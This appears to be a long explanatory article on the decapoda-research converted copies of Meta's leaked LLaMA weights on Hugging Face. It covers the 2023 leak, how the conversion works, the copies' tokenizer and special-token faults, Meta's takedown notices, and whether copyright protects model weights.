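# The decapoda-research copies of Meta's leaked LLaMA weights on Hugging Face

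## How LLaMA was released and leaked, and what a converted copy is

The decapoda-research models were unofficial copies of LLaMA, Meta's family of large language models. Meta had intended LLaMA only for approved researchers, but someone leaked it. Days later, in March 2023, an account called decapoda-research posted the copies on the Hugging Face Hub, a website for sharing AI models. Code for adapting LLaMA cheaply soon downloaded these copies by default. That code broke when the copies went offline, but duplicates remained available elsewhere.

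### Weights, repositories and adapters

A language model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. The program specifies a fixed sequence of arithmetic, and the weights determine its output. Developers produce the weights by training the model on huge amounts of text, while an algorithm gradually adjusts the numbers until the model predicts the next word well.

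Nearly all the expense of making a model like LLaMA goes into producing its weights. In *LLaMA*, the paper that introduced the models, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) put the training time for the largest one at about 21 days on 2,048 high-end Nvidia processors. Copying the finished weights takes no longer than copying any other file of the same size. Anyone with the weights and the matching code can run the model on their own machine, or alter it, without further help from Meta.

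Anyone can open an account on the Hugging Face Hub and publish a model there, in a repository named in the form account/model. Hugging Face, the company behind the site, also maintains Transformers, a free software library. A developer puts a repository's name in a line of code, and Transformers builds the model and loads the weights. The program contains only the name, and the library downloads the files from the Hub the first time the program runs, so the program depends on the repository still being there.

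Fine-tuning means training an existing model, called the base model, further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a task. Without fine-tuning, LLaMA only continues the text it is given, much like autocomplete, so anyone who wanted a chatbot had a reason to fine-tune it.

Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes expensive hardware when a model has billions of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper method that leaves each original table of weights, W, unchanged and trains two thin tables, A and B, whose product, BA, is added to W. A single table in the smallest LLaMA can measure 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. If A and B are eight numbers wide, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead, about 0.4 per cent as many. The resulting file, called a LoRA adapter, is small enough to share easily, but it holds only the changes, so it is useless to anyone who cannot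 get W.

### The release of February 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. The announcement, Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), listed four sizes: 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. (These are rounded. The exact counts in the paper are 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion, and Meta's own download script labelled the third size 30B, which is why both labels turn up in later records.)

Touvron and colleagues reported that the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks, and that it ran on a single graphics processor. The largest version was competitive with the best models that Google and DeepMind had described. Those companies and OpenAI kept their newest weights private and let outsiders use the models, if at all, through a website or a paid API. LLaMA was close to those models in quality, and a university group or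 a determined hobbyist could run it on their own hardware.

Meta released the code and the weights on different terms. It published the code for inference, or running a finished model, on GitHub under an open-source licence. The README file, *LLaMA*, described the code as a "minimal, hackable and readable example" and directed readers who wanted the weights to an application form. Meta decided case by case, and said it would admit academic researchers, people affiliated with government and civil society organisations, and industry laboratories. Approved applicants received a download link by email and pasted it into a script, which fetched the files from Meta's servers. The different terms caused confusion on the day of the release, when a GitHub user asked whether the models could be used in commercial products, having found one statement from Meta that pointed to the open-source licence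 and another that called the licence non-commercial.

Under Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, a licensee could copy the software, pass it on and make modified versions of it, but only for their own non-commercial research. The permission was "personal to you", and any attempt to assign or sublicense it without Meta's written consent was void and ended the licence immediately. The licensee also promised not to use or distribute the material for commercial, military or surveillance purposes, among others, and not to "permit, assist or cause any third party" to do so. Every copy a licensee distributed had to include the text of the licence and a Meta copyright notice.

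These terms plausibly allowed a researcher to give a copy to a collaborator on the same non-commercial project. A public download is much harder to reconcile with them, because the person who posts the files gives recipients no licence and cannot control what they do with them. The wording still left some room for argument, because the definition of "Software" covers programs, algorithms and code but does not mention weights by name. People who got the files from a stranger had also never clicked "I Accept", although the agreement counts use of the software as acceptance.

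### The leak

The arrangement lasted about a week. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the 7-billion- and 65-billion-parameter versions on the technology board of 4chan, an anonymous message board, in a running thread about AI chatbots. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the files to one another, so there is no central server that the files' owner can ask to have shut down.

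Sources disagree by a day about when the torrent was posted on 4chan. Analytics India Magazine puts the post at about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday 2 March, while CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* and The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* date it to Friday 3 March. Thursday is better supported, because the torrent had reached Meta's own GitHub repository by 23:05 UTC that day, according to GitHub's timestamp. That is a little under seven hours after the time Analytics India Magazine gives for the post. It was already Friday by then in most of Europe and in Asia, which may account for some of the confusion.

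A pull request appeared on GitHub, which is a proposal to change a project's files that any user can submit and the project's owners can accept or ignore. It was titled "Save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and included the torrent link alongside the link to Meta's application form. Analytics India Magazine read this as a dig at the application process, which seems right. A second pull request offered a torrent of an alternate set of weights. Meta did not merge the first request into its instructions, but left it up for a while. Slashdot covered the story on 7 March in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, and a reader pointed out that the request had been public for days.

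The torrent worked rather poorly at first. Users on Meta's repository complained that they could find nobody to download from, or that the transfer had stalled. On 4 March, at 16:41 UTC, someone opened another pull request suggesting that people download the weights from Hugging Face because the torrent was "extremely slow". This is the earliest sign on Meta's repository that copies had moved from file-sharing networks to an ordinary website run by a company, with accounts and repository names.

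Besides Hugging Face, there was another route faster than the torrent. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who publishes on GitHub as shawwn (2023), described it in an interview with The Verge on 6 March. Presser had started downloading the torrent, found that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the parts that had already arrived. One contained the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had evidently included it by mistake. The link still worked, and it delivered LLaMA directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. Presser told the public about the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. Presser started work on a replacement, and about 90 minutes later had put a full copy on a commercial storage service that doesn't charge for downloads and pointed a download script at it.

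Presser's story is first-hand and specific, and it fits with the report in Analytics India Magazine that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files. It also suggests that Meta could close its own link almost immediately, but that doing so did not affect the copies people had already made. shawwn assumed that thousands of people went on to use the replacement. Meta could perhaps have traced the leaker by comparing the link with its records, as Presser expected it could, but identifying the leaker would not have recovered the files.

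### What Meta told the press

Meta's public response was mild. In a statement to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson said that Meta had shared LLaMA for research, as it had earlier models, and acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". The spokesperson said Meta still believed that "the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness". The statement neither confirmed nor denied the leak. Meta declined to discuss with The Verge whether the files were authentic or where they had come from, but a researcher who compared them with the official files found that they matched. Meta told Fortune (2023) that it would not give up its open research practices.

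Plenty of people had plainly succeeded by that stage, although Meta's statement said only "tried". Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had looked for a middle way between open and closed and had ended up with a model that was still relatively closed to the general public "but accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Meta was privately less relaxed than its statement suggests, and had already begun sending removal requests to sites that hosted copies.

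### Files that most software could not load

Someone who had the leaked files could run LLaMA, but it was awkward because the weights came in Meta's own format. *Inference of the Llama Language Model (and Alpaca, Vicuna, ...)*, a guide on the forum of the open-source translation project OpenNMT, describes them as files with names such as "consolidated.00.pth", each holding one slice, or shard, of the model. The smallest LLaMA has one shard and the largest has eight. Meta's code was designed to run one process per shard, normally each on its own graphics processor. A user who tried to spread the smallest model over two processors got an error message about the mismatch.

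The smallest model also needed close to 30 gigabytes of graphics memory in Meta's setup, according to Analytics India Magazine, which is more than almost any consumer card has. Within days, enthusiasts used a library called bitsandbytes to store each weight in fewer bits, which let them run the model on an ordinary gaming card.

The first results were often disappointing as well. shawwn blamed the default settings in Meta's example code, which had no repetition penalty and let the model "yammer on and on" about the same thing. With better settings, he found the output close to GPT-3's. That is one user's judgement from a few days of experiments, but it explains why early opinions of LLaMA varied so much. The repository also had no training code, so developers who wanted to fine-tune the model had to find it elsewhere.

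Most developers who wanted to use LLaMA elsewhere wanted to use it in Transformers. The library already had the missing features: a choice of settings for generating text, support for bitsandbytes, and tools for training. Programs for chatting with models on personal computers also relied on it. But Transformers could not read Meta's files. It needs a configuration file that describes the model's structure, weights with the names its code uses, and a tokenizer (the component that turns text into numbered pieces for the model and back again) in a form it can read. Meta's files used different names and a different layout. In the first days of March, the library also had no code for LLaMA's design.

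A converted copy of LLaMA holds the same weights as the original, renamed and rearranged so that Transformers can load them. A script can do this without any new training. Mora's *Fix broken link*, a small correction to the page of a later copy, kept the page's description of that copy as Meta's official model put through Hugging Face's conversion script. Anyone who wanted to convert the weights had to obtain the originals, then find the right version of the script and a machine with enough memory to run it. 4chan users were soon circulating a setup guide that told readers to add modified Hugging Face weights to what they had downloaded. It would be far simpler for one person to convert the weights and put them on the Hub, where everyone else could load them by typing the copy's name.

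## What the repository files show: the uploads and their faults

The decapoda-research account posted its first converted copy of LLaMA on 5 March 2023, within days of the leak. The original repositories are gone, but other users had already duplicated them, and at least one duplicate kept the commit history.

### The uploads of March 2023

The Hub stores each repository in Git, a system that saves every change as a "commit" with an author, a date and a short message. baffo32 (2023), in *decapoda-research-llama-7B-hf*, republished the 7-billion-parameter copy with its earlier commits intact. A user with the pseudonym dustydecapod made all of these:

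| Date (2023) | Commit | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | a04e603 | initial commit |
| 5 March | 0a1e291 | Initial import of LLaMA-7B |
| 5 March | 84fd0de | update readme |
| 8 March | 47dc237 | remove previous, unreliable conversion |
| 8 March | 9c4cbdb | add latest conversion results |
| 9 March | 5f98eef | update generation config |

Good evidence supports this log. Git calculates a commit's identifier from the files, the message, the author, the date and the commits before it, so two repositories that contain the same commit identifier have the same history up to that commit. The last identifier in the table also appears in the settings files of models that other developers built from decapoda-research/llama-7b-hf. Git accepts whatever date the uploader's software supplies, but these dates fit the timing of the leak and of the first code that used the copies, which appeared by 13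 March.

The log begins a day after someone on Meta's GitHub repository recommended getting the weights from Hugging Face, so decapoda-research was probably not the first account to post them there. dustydecapod did not record what was unreliable about the first conversion. The replacement came two days after Meta's removal notice of 6 March.

The account also posted larger models. In *rename tokenizer name*, yuchenlin corrected a settings file that still contained a path to decapoda-research/llama-13b-hf, and the example code in baseten's *alpaca 30b* loads decapoda-research/llama-30b-hf. The page for *llama-30b*, another 30B copy, credits decapoda-research as the "coordinating repo", which suggests that at least one uploader saw the account as a central source. These files do not show whether the account also posted the 65-billion-parameter model.

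dustydecapod did not present the weights as free of restrictions. A Chinese model directory preserved the opening of the 7B model card, the descriptive page that accompanies a repository, as decapoda-research's *llama-7b-hf*. It describes the model as "under a special license" and refers readers to a LICENSE file. That file was there from the first import, according to the log that baffo32 kept, and dustydecapod never changed the card after 5 March. Another uploader, in *LLama 7B Hugging Face model*, copied the licence statement from decapoda-research, including the words "Non-commercial bespoke license", and offered to delete the files if they broke a policy.

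Most of the card was evidently Meta's own text. Xiaodong's *llama-7b-hf* reproduced a version with the same opening, followed by Meta's benchmark results and its warning against using LLaMA in applications without further risk evaluation. That page has no instruction to apply to Meta first. Downloaders could have learned some of Meta's terms from a licence file and a non-commercial label, but neither could give them Meta's permission. Some copies lacked the label. Rashad tagged *LLaMA-7B*, a copy of unstated origin, with Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows commercial use.

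### How the conversion works

Hugging Face's script *convert_llama_weights_to_hf.py* contains the whole procedure. The library did not yet include the script, so dustydecapod must have done the same job with an earlier draft or something similar.

The script first loads Meta's shards into ordinary memory and, for every size above 7B, joins them. Meta had split some tables of weights between rows and others between columns, so the script has to rejoin each one the right way. At two bytes per weight, the 65B model needs 130 gigabytes of memory, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warned users, and few home computers have that much.

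The next step is to rename the tensors, the tables of weights that the software looks up by name. Meta's "layers.0.attention.wq.weight" becomes "model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight", and so on through every layer.

Two tensors in each layer also need their rows in a different order. To decide which earlier words matter to the current one, the model calculates a list of numbers called a query for the current word and a list called a key for each earlier word. It multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives a score:

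score = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + q₁₂₈k₁₂₈

The model does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, each of which uses 128 numbers in LLaMA. Before calculating the score, the software encodes each word's position by rotating pairs of these numbers through an angle that grows with the position. Meta's code pairs neighbours, such as the first and second numbers, whereas Transformers pairs the first with the 65th, the second with the 66th, and so on. The script therefore moves the odd-numbered rows of each head into the first half and the even-numbered rows into the second half, in both the query and key tensors. The same pairs still rotate together, and because the queries and keys are reordered in the same way, the score is unchanged.

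If the script did not reorder the rows, the model would still load, but Transformers would rotate the wrong pairs and the output would be worse. No evidence links this fault to the version that dustydecapod withdrew.

Finally, the script writes the results in a form that Transformers can read. Early versions produced one file per layer and one more for the remaining tensors, which came to 33 files for the 7B model, plus an index showing which file held each tensor. A configuration file gives the model's dimensions, such as 32 layers and 32 heads for the 7B model. The tokenizer consists of Meta's vocabulary file and some short text files of settings.

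The conversion moves some of the learned numbers to different rows but doesn't change their values. The only new numbers are the speeds at which the pairs rotate, which the script calculates from a fixed formula. A correctly converted copy therefore contains all of LLaMA, and anyone who has one could reverse the steps to get back to Meta's format.

The official script also had bugs at first. Hugging Face's *Rework a bit the LLaMA conversion script* fixed one that inflated the 13B files from 26 gigabytes to 37, with a comment that this happened "for some reason".

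### The tokenizer's changed name

When dustydecapod uploaded the files, Transformers did not officially support LLaMA. A developer called zphang had written the necessary code in a fork, a separate copy of the library, and asked Hugging Face to merge it. On 13 March, the instructions for *Alpaca (Low-Rank Edition)* (2023), a project for fine-tuning LLaMA with little computing power, still told users to install zphang's fork before loading decapoda-research/llama-7b-hf.

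Hugging Face merged LLaMA support into Transformers no later than 17 March. By that day candowu (2023), in *ValueError*, could load LLaMA's classes from the main development version, and someone replying there referred to the merge as already done. On 18 March, unojcn9f (2023), in *FYI*, told users of a fine-tuned model about the merge. The uploads therefore preceded official support by more than a week. People who installed Transformers in the usual way had to wait longer, because the numbered release at the time, 4.27.1, did not include LLaMA.

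Before the merge, the programmers renamed the tokenizer class from LLaMATokenizer, as it was in zphang's earlier code, to LlamaTokenizer. XuyaoWang (2023), in *Solve BUG:AttributeError*, ran into the change on 16 March while following the instructions for Stanford's Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. decapoda-research's settings file still had the old name. When a program let Transformers choose the tokenizer automatically, the library looked for a class with exactly that name, found none, and stopped with an error.

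This happened to candowu, whose report drew 50 comments. The fix was to change three letters in a text file, but many people did not know where to find it, and some had a different problem that produced a similar message. One user restored the old capitals in a private version of the library. Another posted a program that tried combinations of upper- and lower-case letters until one worked.

Many copiers made the correction themselves. baffo32's duplicate has a 10 April commit called "fix casing", and luodian (2023) made the same change in *llama-13b-hf* on 22 April. linhvu (2023) duplicated the original as *decapoda-research-llama-7b-hf* on 30 May and edited the tokenizer settings the same day, so the original may well have still been uncorrected almost three months after its upload. The old name also affected Hugging Face's own software for serving models. In a code change titled *fix*,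 a contributor cited decapoda-research/llama-7b-hf as a reason to make that software try LlamaTokenizer first and choose a tokenizer automatically only if that failed.

### Models that did not know when to stop

The wrong class name stopped a program immediately, so users noticed it, but faults in the special tokens could go unnoticed until someone had paid for a training run.

LLaMA's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each with an ID number. Token 0 stands for unknown text, token 1 marks the beginning of a text, and token 2, the end-of-sequence token, marks its end. A fine-tuned model finishes an answer properly only if it has learned to produce the end-of-sequence token and the software recognises that token as the signal to stop. decapoda-research's files interfered with both the learning and the recognition.

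The first fault was in the tokenizer's settings, which gave the text of all three markers as an empty string, meaning a piece of text with no characters in it. Developers who built on the copy left good evidence of this by accident. When they saved a tokenizer with their own model, Transformers also saved the path of the file it had come from. usoni1, in *Update tokenizer_config.json*, proposed a correction to a published model whose settings had three empty strings and a path to commit 5f98eef of decapoda-research/llama-7b-hf. Another model's *tokenizer config* has the same empty strings and the same commit in a path from a different computer. (usoni1's proposal filled in the markers but put a stray slash in the one for unknown text.)

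Stanford's training code shows how an empty string could spoil a fine-tune. The code took the text of the end-of-sequence token from the tokenizer and added it to the end of every example answer. If the text was empty, the code added nothing, and the model trained on thousands of answers, none of which ended with the token. The code had a safeguard that supplied missing tokens, but it ran only when the tokenizer's value was None, which in Python means no value, so it did not catch an empty string.

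A developer who fine-tuned LLaMA with this code found that the model kept writing until it reached the length limit. The developer traced this to the empty strings, proposed a change to the safeguard, and reported that a model trained with the new code stopped correctly. decapoda-research's files had the fault that the developer described, but the developer did not say which copy of LLaMA they used, so the failure may have had another source. Hugging Face's official script also wrote an empty list of special tokens at first, and jeffwan published a conversion with the same empty list in *llama-7b-hf*.

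The second fault is easier to attribute to the decapoda-research account. The configuration of a fine-tune by Padlex, in *Ludii-LLaMA-7b / config.json*, names decapoda-research/llama-7b-hf as its source and numbers the beginning marker 0, the end marker 1 and the padding token −1. Padding fills out shorter texts when a model handles several at once. LLaMA has no padding token, so developers usually use number 0. Each of the three numbers in the file is one too low. With these settings, software treats the beginning marker as the signal to stop and continues past the real end marker when the model produces it.

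tloen, in *alpaca-lora*, blamed the account by name. Under the comment "unwind broken decapoda-research config", tloen's code resets the numbers to 1, 2 and 0 every time it loads a model. larrylawl, in *Update `config.json` with correct `pad_token_id`*, proposed the same three numbers for a published model. A user in *Error when generating multiple outputs using hugging face generation* found out what the padding number did: the software looked for entry −1 in a table that starts at 0, and crashed.

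These inherited mistakes help trace where a model came from. A path to commit 5f98eef means that someone loaded that version of the tokenizer before the published file took its final form. The three wrong numbers are weaker evidence by themselves, because Rashad's copy has them too and nothing connects it to decapoda-research. Only people who published something left such traces, so the files cannot show how many others downloaded the weights, who they were or why.

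### The corrected copies of April 2023

By April other users were publishing new conversions. huggyllama (2023) posted *llama-13b* on 3 April and updated its tokenizer on 7 April, and yahma (2023) posted *llama-13b-hf* on 8 April. In the card for the 7B version, which survives in a copy called *LLaMA Model Card*, yahma wrote that the conversion "should resolve the EOS token issues" (EOS means end-of-sequence). yahma published the weights openly, but the card's instructions were to use them only if Meta had already approved the user and the user had lost their copy or had trouble converting it.

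Hugging Face had also changed its script. The later version loads Meta's vocabulary through the library's tokenizer class and saves the result, so the special tokens no longer depend on settings typed in by hand.

Users were unsure how much they had to replace. In *Breaking changes in transformer lib*, one asked whether the weights needed converting again from Meta's originals, after hearing conflicting claims. The tokenizer faults did not require that, because the mistakes were in text files separate from the weights. A popular chat program had begun to download new tokenizer files and overwrite the old ones. But developers who had already fine-tuned a model without end markers had to train it again, because new files could not repair it.

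## What the legal notices show: Meta's removal requests and their limits

Meta asked Hugging Face to take down leaked LLaMA weights on 6 March 2023, the day after decapoda-research's first upload. Two weeks later, it sent GitHub a notice about a script for downloading them. Meta alleged copyright infringement in both requests, and there is no sign that either led to the removal of anything belonging to decapoda-research.

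The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, lets a copyright owner send a website a notice identifying material that infringes its rights. According to GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, a site that follows the removal procedure is not liable for what its users posted. The uploader can respond with a counter-notice stating that the removal was a mistake. GitHub then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner has gone to court, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*.

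### The request to Hugging Face

Hugging Face keeps a public register of the takedown notices it receives. A version that runs to 4 July 2024 lists 15 notices, including ones from the New York Times and the Pokémon Company. Only one is from Meta, dated 6 March 2023 and filed as "2023-03-06-LLAMA.md". The register has columns for the date, sender and file, but not for the repositories the sender wanted removed.

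Hugging Face's staff named one target of Meta's requests, the repository nyanko7/LLaMA-65B, in a thread on its discussion page titled *Legal issue(s)*. They wrote that Meta had requested a takedown of "this published model" and considered it an unauthorised distribution that infringed copyright. They said they were investigating and asked the owner and Meta to respond, in public if possible, "for accountability and transparency". They also linked to a discussion at ricecake/LLaMA, so the request probably covered that repository too. The thread contains no reply from Meta.

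The owner of nyanko7/LLaMA-65B replied that the repository was "merely a dataset dump" and was not meant to infringe anyone's rights. The owner then suggested that Hugging Face might be interested in two other repositories, ricecake/LLaMA and decapoda-research/llama-65b-hf.

This was a weak defence, but it is good evidence about decapoda-research. It indicates that the account had a repository for the 65-billion-parameter model as well as the three smaller sizes. It also means that someone had publicly pointed the account out to Hugging Face, in a thread that the company's staff had opened about unauthorised copies of LLaMA.

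At least one repository seems to have gone offline quickly. Vice reported that the user's repository was down but said it was on GitHub, which looks like a mistake. The notice Vice quoted matches the Hugging Face post word for word, and Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had shared it. Slashdot had also picked up the story by 7 March, two weeks before Meta's notice to GitHub. The missing repository was therefore probably nyanko7/LLaMA-65B or ricecake/LLaMA. It is unclear whether Hugging Face disabled it or the owner took it down.

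Delangue also warned users against uploading LLaMA weights. The 6 March request evidently did not get decapoda-research's 7B copy removed, since another user could still duplicate it on 30 May.

No known public notice names decapoda-research. The account does not appear in Meta's notice to GitHub or in the index of Hugging Face's register, but Meta may still have complained about it. The index does not list repositories, and it would not include a private email from Meta to Hugging Face or to dustydecapod. Meta could also have sent a request after July 2024.

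Some uploaders treated the lack of notices as a sign that Meta did not mind. In another of Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* threads, a user complained that someone had published a fine-tuned LLaMA as a complete set of weights instead of a delta, a file of differences that is useless without the original model. The uploader answered that Meta would be filing DMCA notices if it objected, but agreed to switch to a delta "out of respect, not legal obligation". Another user claimed that "dozens, if not hundreds" of complete LLaMA fine-tunes were on the site without complaint. That was a guess made during an angry argument, and Hugging Face's staff closed the thread over personal attacks while promising to look into the original report. Still, it suggests that clearing the site would have taken a year of notices, and Meta's one entry in the register did not discourage people from posting more.

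### The notice to GitHub

The text of the second request is public. A company called OpSec Online sent Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) to GitHub on 20 March, targeting shawwn/llama-dl, Shawn Presser's download script. The notice covered the script but not the LLaMA weights, which were on a commercial storage service.

The letter reads like a template for film or music piracy. OpSec accused GitHub's site of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading and/or streaming" of Meta's content, and wrote that nobody could "exhibit" that content without Meta's written permission. The Hugging Face post shares some unusual phrases with the letter, including "Meta Properties", so Meta probably used a similar letter there. To identify the copyrighted work, OpSec gave LLaMA's name and a link to Meta's announcement. The notice did not mention weights or explain which part of LLaMA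 was subject to copyright. This omission was significant because Meta had published LLaMA's code under an open-source licence, and people used the script to get the weights.

OpSec also asked GitHub to take action against the account holder and stated that "all or most of the forks" (other users' copies) infringed to the same extent as the original repository. Because of that statement, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network, including Presser's, under its rule for networks of more than 100 repositories.

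The number is large, but it is a count of copies of a script. Disabling them would have made LLaMA harder for newcomers to find, but it could not delete the weights from the storage service and had no effect on the torrent or the converted copies on the Hugging Face Hub.

The outcome also does not show that Meta's claim was sound. GitHub publishes the notices it receives partly to document their potential to discourage speech, and it states that publishing a notice implies no judgement about its merit. Most hosts will comply even with a weak claim, because refusing would forfeit their legal protection and put them at risk of a lawsuit over a stranger's files.

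### The draft counter-notice

A counter-notice for llama-dl, dated 31 March 2023, is also circulating. It asks GitHub to restore the repository because LLaMA "is not copyrightable", and gives four reasons.

Putting a work online does not end its copyright. The first claim, that most of LLaMA's training data was already in the public domain, is based on confusing material that anyone can read with material that nobody owns. Vice listed books, academic papers and code from GitHub among the sources of that data.

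The draft's other three reasons are better. The first is that neural networks mainly learn facts and ideas, which copyright does not protect. The second is the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect an expression if there is hardly any other way to express the same idea. According to the draft, the information in LLaMA is inseparable from the form it takes in the weights. The third is that the weights are functional, because they come from mathematical algorithms and exist to make the model work.

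The counter-notice is a draft that a chatbot apparently wrote. The published version begins with an instruction to compose a reply "on the basis that neural networks trained on public data are not copyrightable" and ends with blank fields for a name, address, telephone number and email address. A valid counter-notice needs the uploader's contact details, and there is no evidence that anyone filled them in and sent the draft to GitHub.

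Some people may have sent other replies. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, wrote that Meta eventually gave up on its takedown requests as LLaMA spread and "parties began contesting" them. Peter Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton and Mark Lemley is a law professor at Stanford, so their account deserves some weight. But the only document they cited for this is Meta's notice to GitHub, which doesn't mention a reply.

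A completed counter-notice would have forced Meta to sue within about two weeks or let the script go back up. Suing would have meant asking a court to decide whether copyright protects model weights, and Meta could easily have lost.

### Whether copyright protects weights

Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, at least in the United States, mainly because it requires a human author. In guidance on AI-generated material published on 16 March 2023, four days before Meta's notice to GitHub, the US Copyright Office said it would not register a work that a machine produces without creative input from a person. It compared a user's prompt to "instructions to a commissioned artist".

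Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training. A developer chooses the data and the method, but an algorithm rather than a person sets each of the model's billions of numbers. This comparison is open to some dispute, because a laboratory can deliberately shape a model's behaviour, for instance by training it on texts that express a particular political view. They acknowledge this, but consider such control at least as indirect as writing a prompt.

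A second argument against copyright in weights is that they are functional. US copyright law excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection, and weights amount to a procedure for turning an input into an output.

One objection is that copyright also covers ordinary software, which is functional too. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a US appeals court held that this protection extends to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Someone who downloads LLaMA copies every number exactly, just as a software pirate copies every byte. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code still carries a human's expression because a compiler produces it from source code that a programmer wrote, while weights have no equivalent human-written original.

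A developer could try to claim the weights as a compilation of the training data instead, but US law protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively, and collecting whatever is available on the internet hardly qualifies. The developer could also argue that the weights store memorised copies of works it owns. That would be a risky argument for an AI company, because authors suing over training data say much the same about their own books. In a Business Insider report summarised in Plagiarism Today's *Llama Drama*, Kali Hays made the related point that Meta had used copyright to protect its model while arguing against everyone else's copyright claims.

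If Henderson and Lemley are right, Meta had no proper basis for a DMCA notice over the weights. Meta could try to enforce its licence instead, but it is doubtful that this would work against people who had downloaded LLaMA from decapoda-research, because a contract binds only those who agreed to it.

US law has still not settled whether copyright protects model weights. In August 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found no settled precedent and judged copyright in weights unlikely, though it relied on Henderson and Lemley for that view. The law firm Finnegan reported in March 2026 that the Supreme Court had declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a computer-generated image. The refusal left the requirement of a human author in place. This supports the argument against copyright in weights only indirectly, because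 the court did not rule on the merits and the case did not concern weights.

The most direct decision comes from China, where the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled on 31 March 2025 on an animation effect in Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. A rival app had used a model with almost identical structure and parameters to Douyin's. According to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025), the court protected Douyin's model under unfair-competition law, not copyright law. It relied on Douyin's investment in the model and the commercial advantage the rival had taken. Meta would have had trouble using that reasoning against a pseudonymous account that gave the weights away for free, although a company selling a product built on them might have been more exposed.

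Courts and officials have paid more attention to the separate question of whether weights can contain illegal copies of the works used in training. The US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that they can when a model has memorised a work, according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases "Pre-Publication Version" of Report on Copyright Issues*. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) found no clear answer in the US statute. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) discusses a preliminary ruling of 31 July 2026 in which a Munich court took up the issue. These disputes concern the rights of writers and musicians, so a ruling that LLaMA contained a novel would not make Meta the owner of the weights.

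### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They asked how many researchers had received LLaMA, how Meta had chosen them, what it had done to stop the weights from spreading and how it had tracked the model's distribution since the release. They also requested documents "including any DMCA takedown notices, cease and desist letters, or similar efforts".

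Meta had until 15 June to answer the Senate letter. The request covered private letters as well as public notices, so a full reply could have settled whether Meta ever pursued decapoda-research. No written reply has come to light. Zuckerberg declined to comment for VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, but told employees at a meeting that week that Meta remained committed to "an open science-based approach to AI research".

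The senators were more interested in Meta's decision to release LLaMA than in the people who had copied it. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks, described the protections as "seemingly minimal" and wrote that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They also argued that, once released, open models "will always be available to bad actors". If so, the takedown notices they were asking for could have done little good.

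Several people VentureBeat interviewed objected to the letter. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, did not consider LLaMA's release an unacceptable risk and doubted that withholding it would have made much difference to the spread of language models. A research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had already released a better model. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, expected lawmakers to start putting pressure on the platforms that hosted open models. Neither commented on Meta's removal requests, but Manning's point weakens the case for a long campaign against copies of LLaMA, since by June people could get other capable models to run themselves.

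### Llama 2 and the notice of 2026

Meta published the licence for Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter. Meta offered the new weights to businesses as well as researchers and stopped trying to restrict them to people it had approved. The licence did not cover the first LLaMA, so it did not authorise the decapoda-research copies.

Llama 2's terms still did not allow users to improve other large language models with the model or its output, and they listed other prohibited uses. Meta dropped the first restriction with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but required developers who built on that model to start their own model's name with "Llama". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes the Llama models as open-weight rather than open source because their licences are restrictive and Meta did not release the training code.

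In 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce rules of this kind on how people use a model, but Meta has continued to send notices. In May 2026 the Heretic Free Software Project announced that it had removed all Llama derivatives from the weight repositories it controlled after receiving a legal notice from a representative of Meta, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* and AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. Neither article reproduces the notice, so it is unclear whether Meta relied on copyright, a breach of the licence or something else.

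Meta released a later model, Muse Glimmer, on much simpler terms. Willison (2026) reported that the 30-billion-parameter model has an Apache 2.0 licence, and called this an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". Anyone could post a converted copy without Meta's approval if they kept the licence and the required notices.

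## What dependent code and copies show: use, disappearance and replacement

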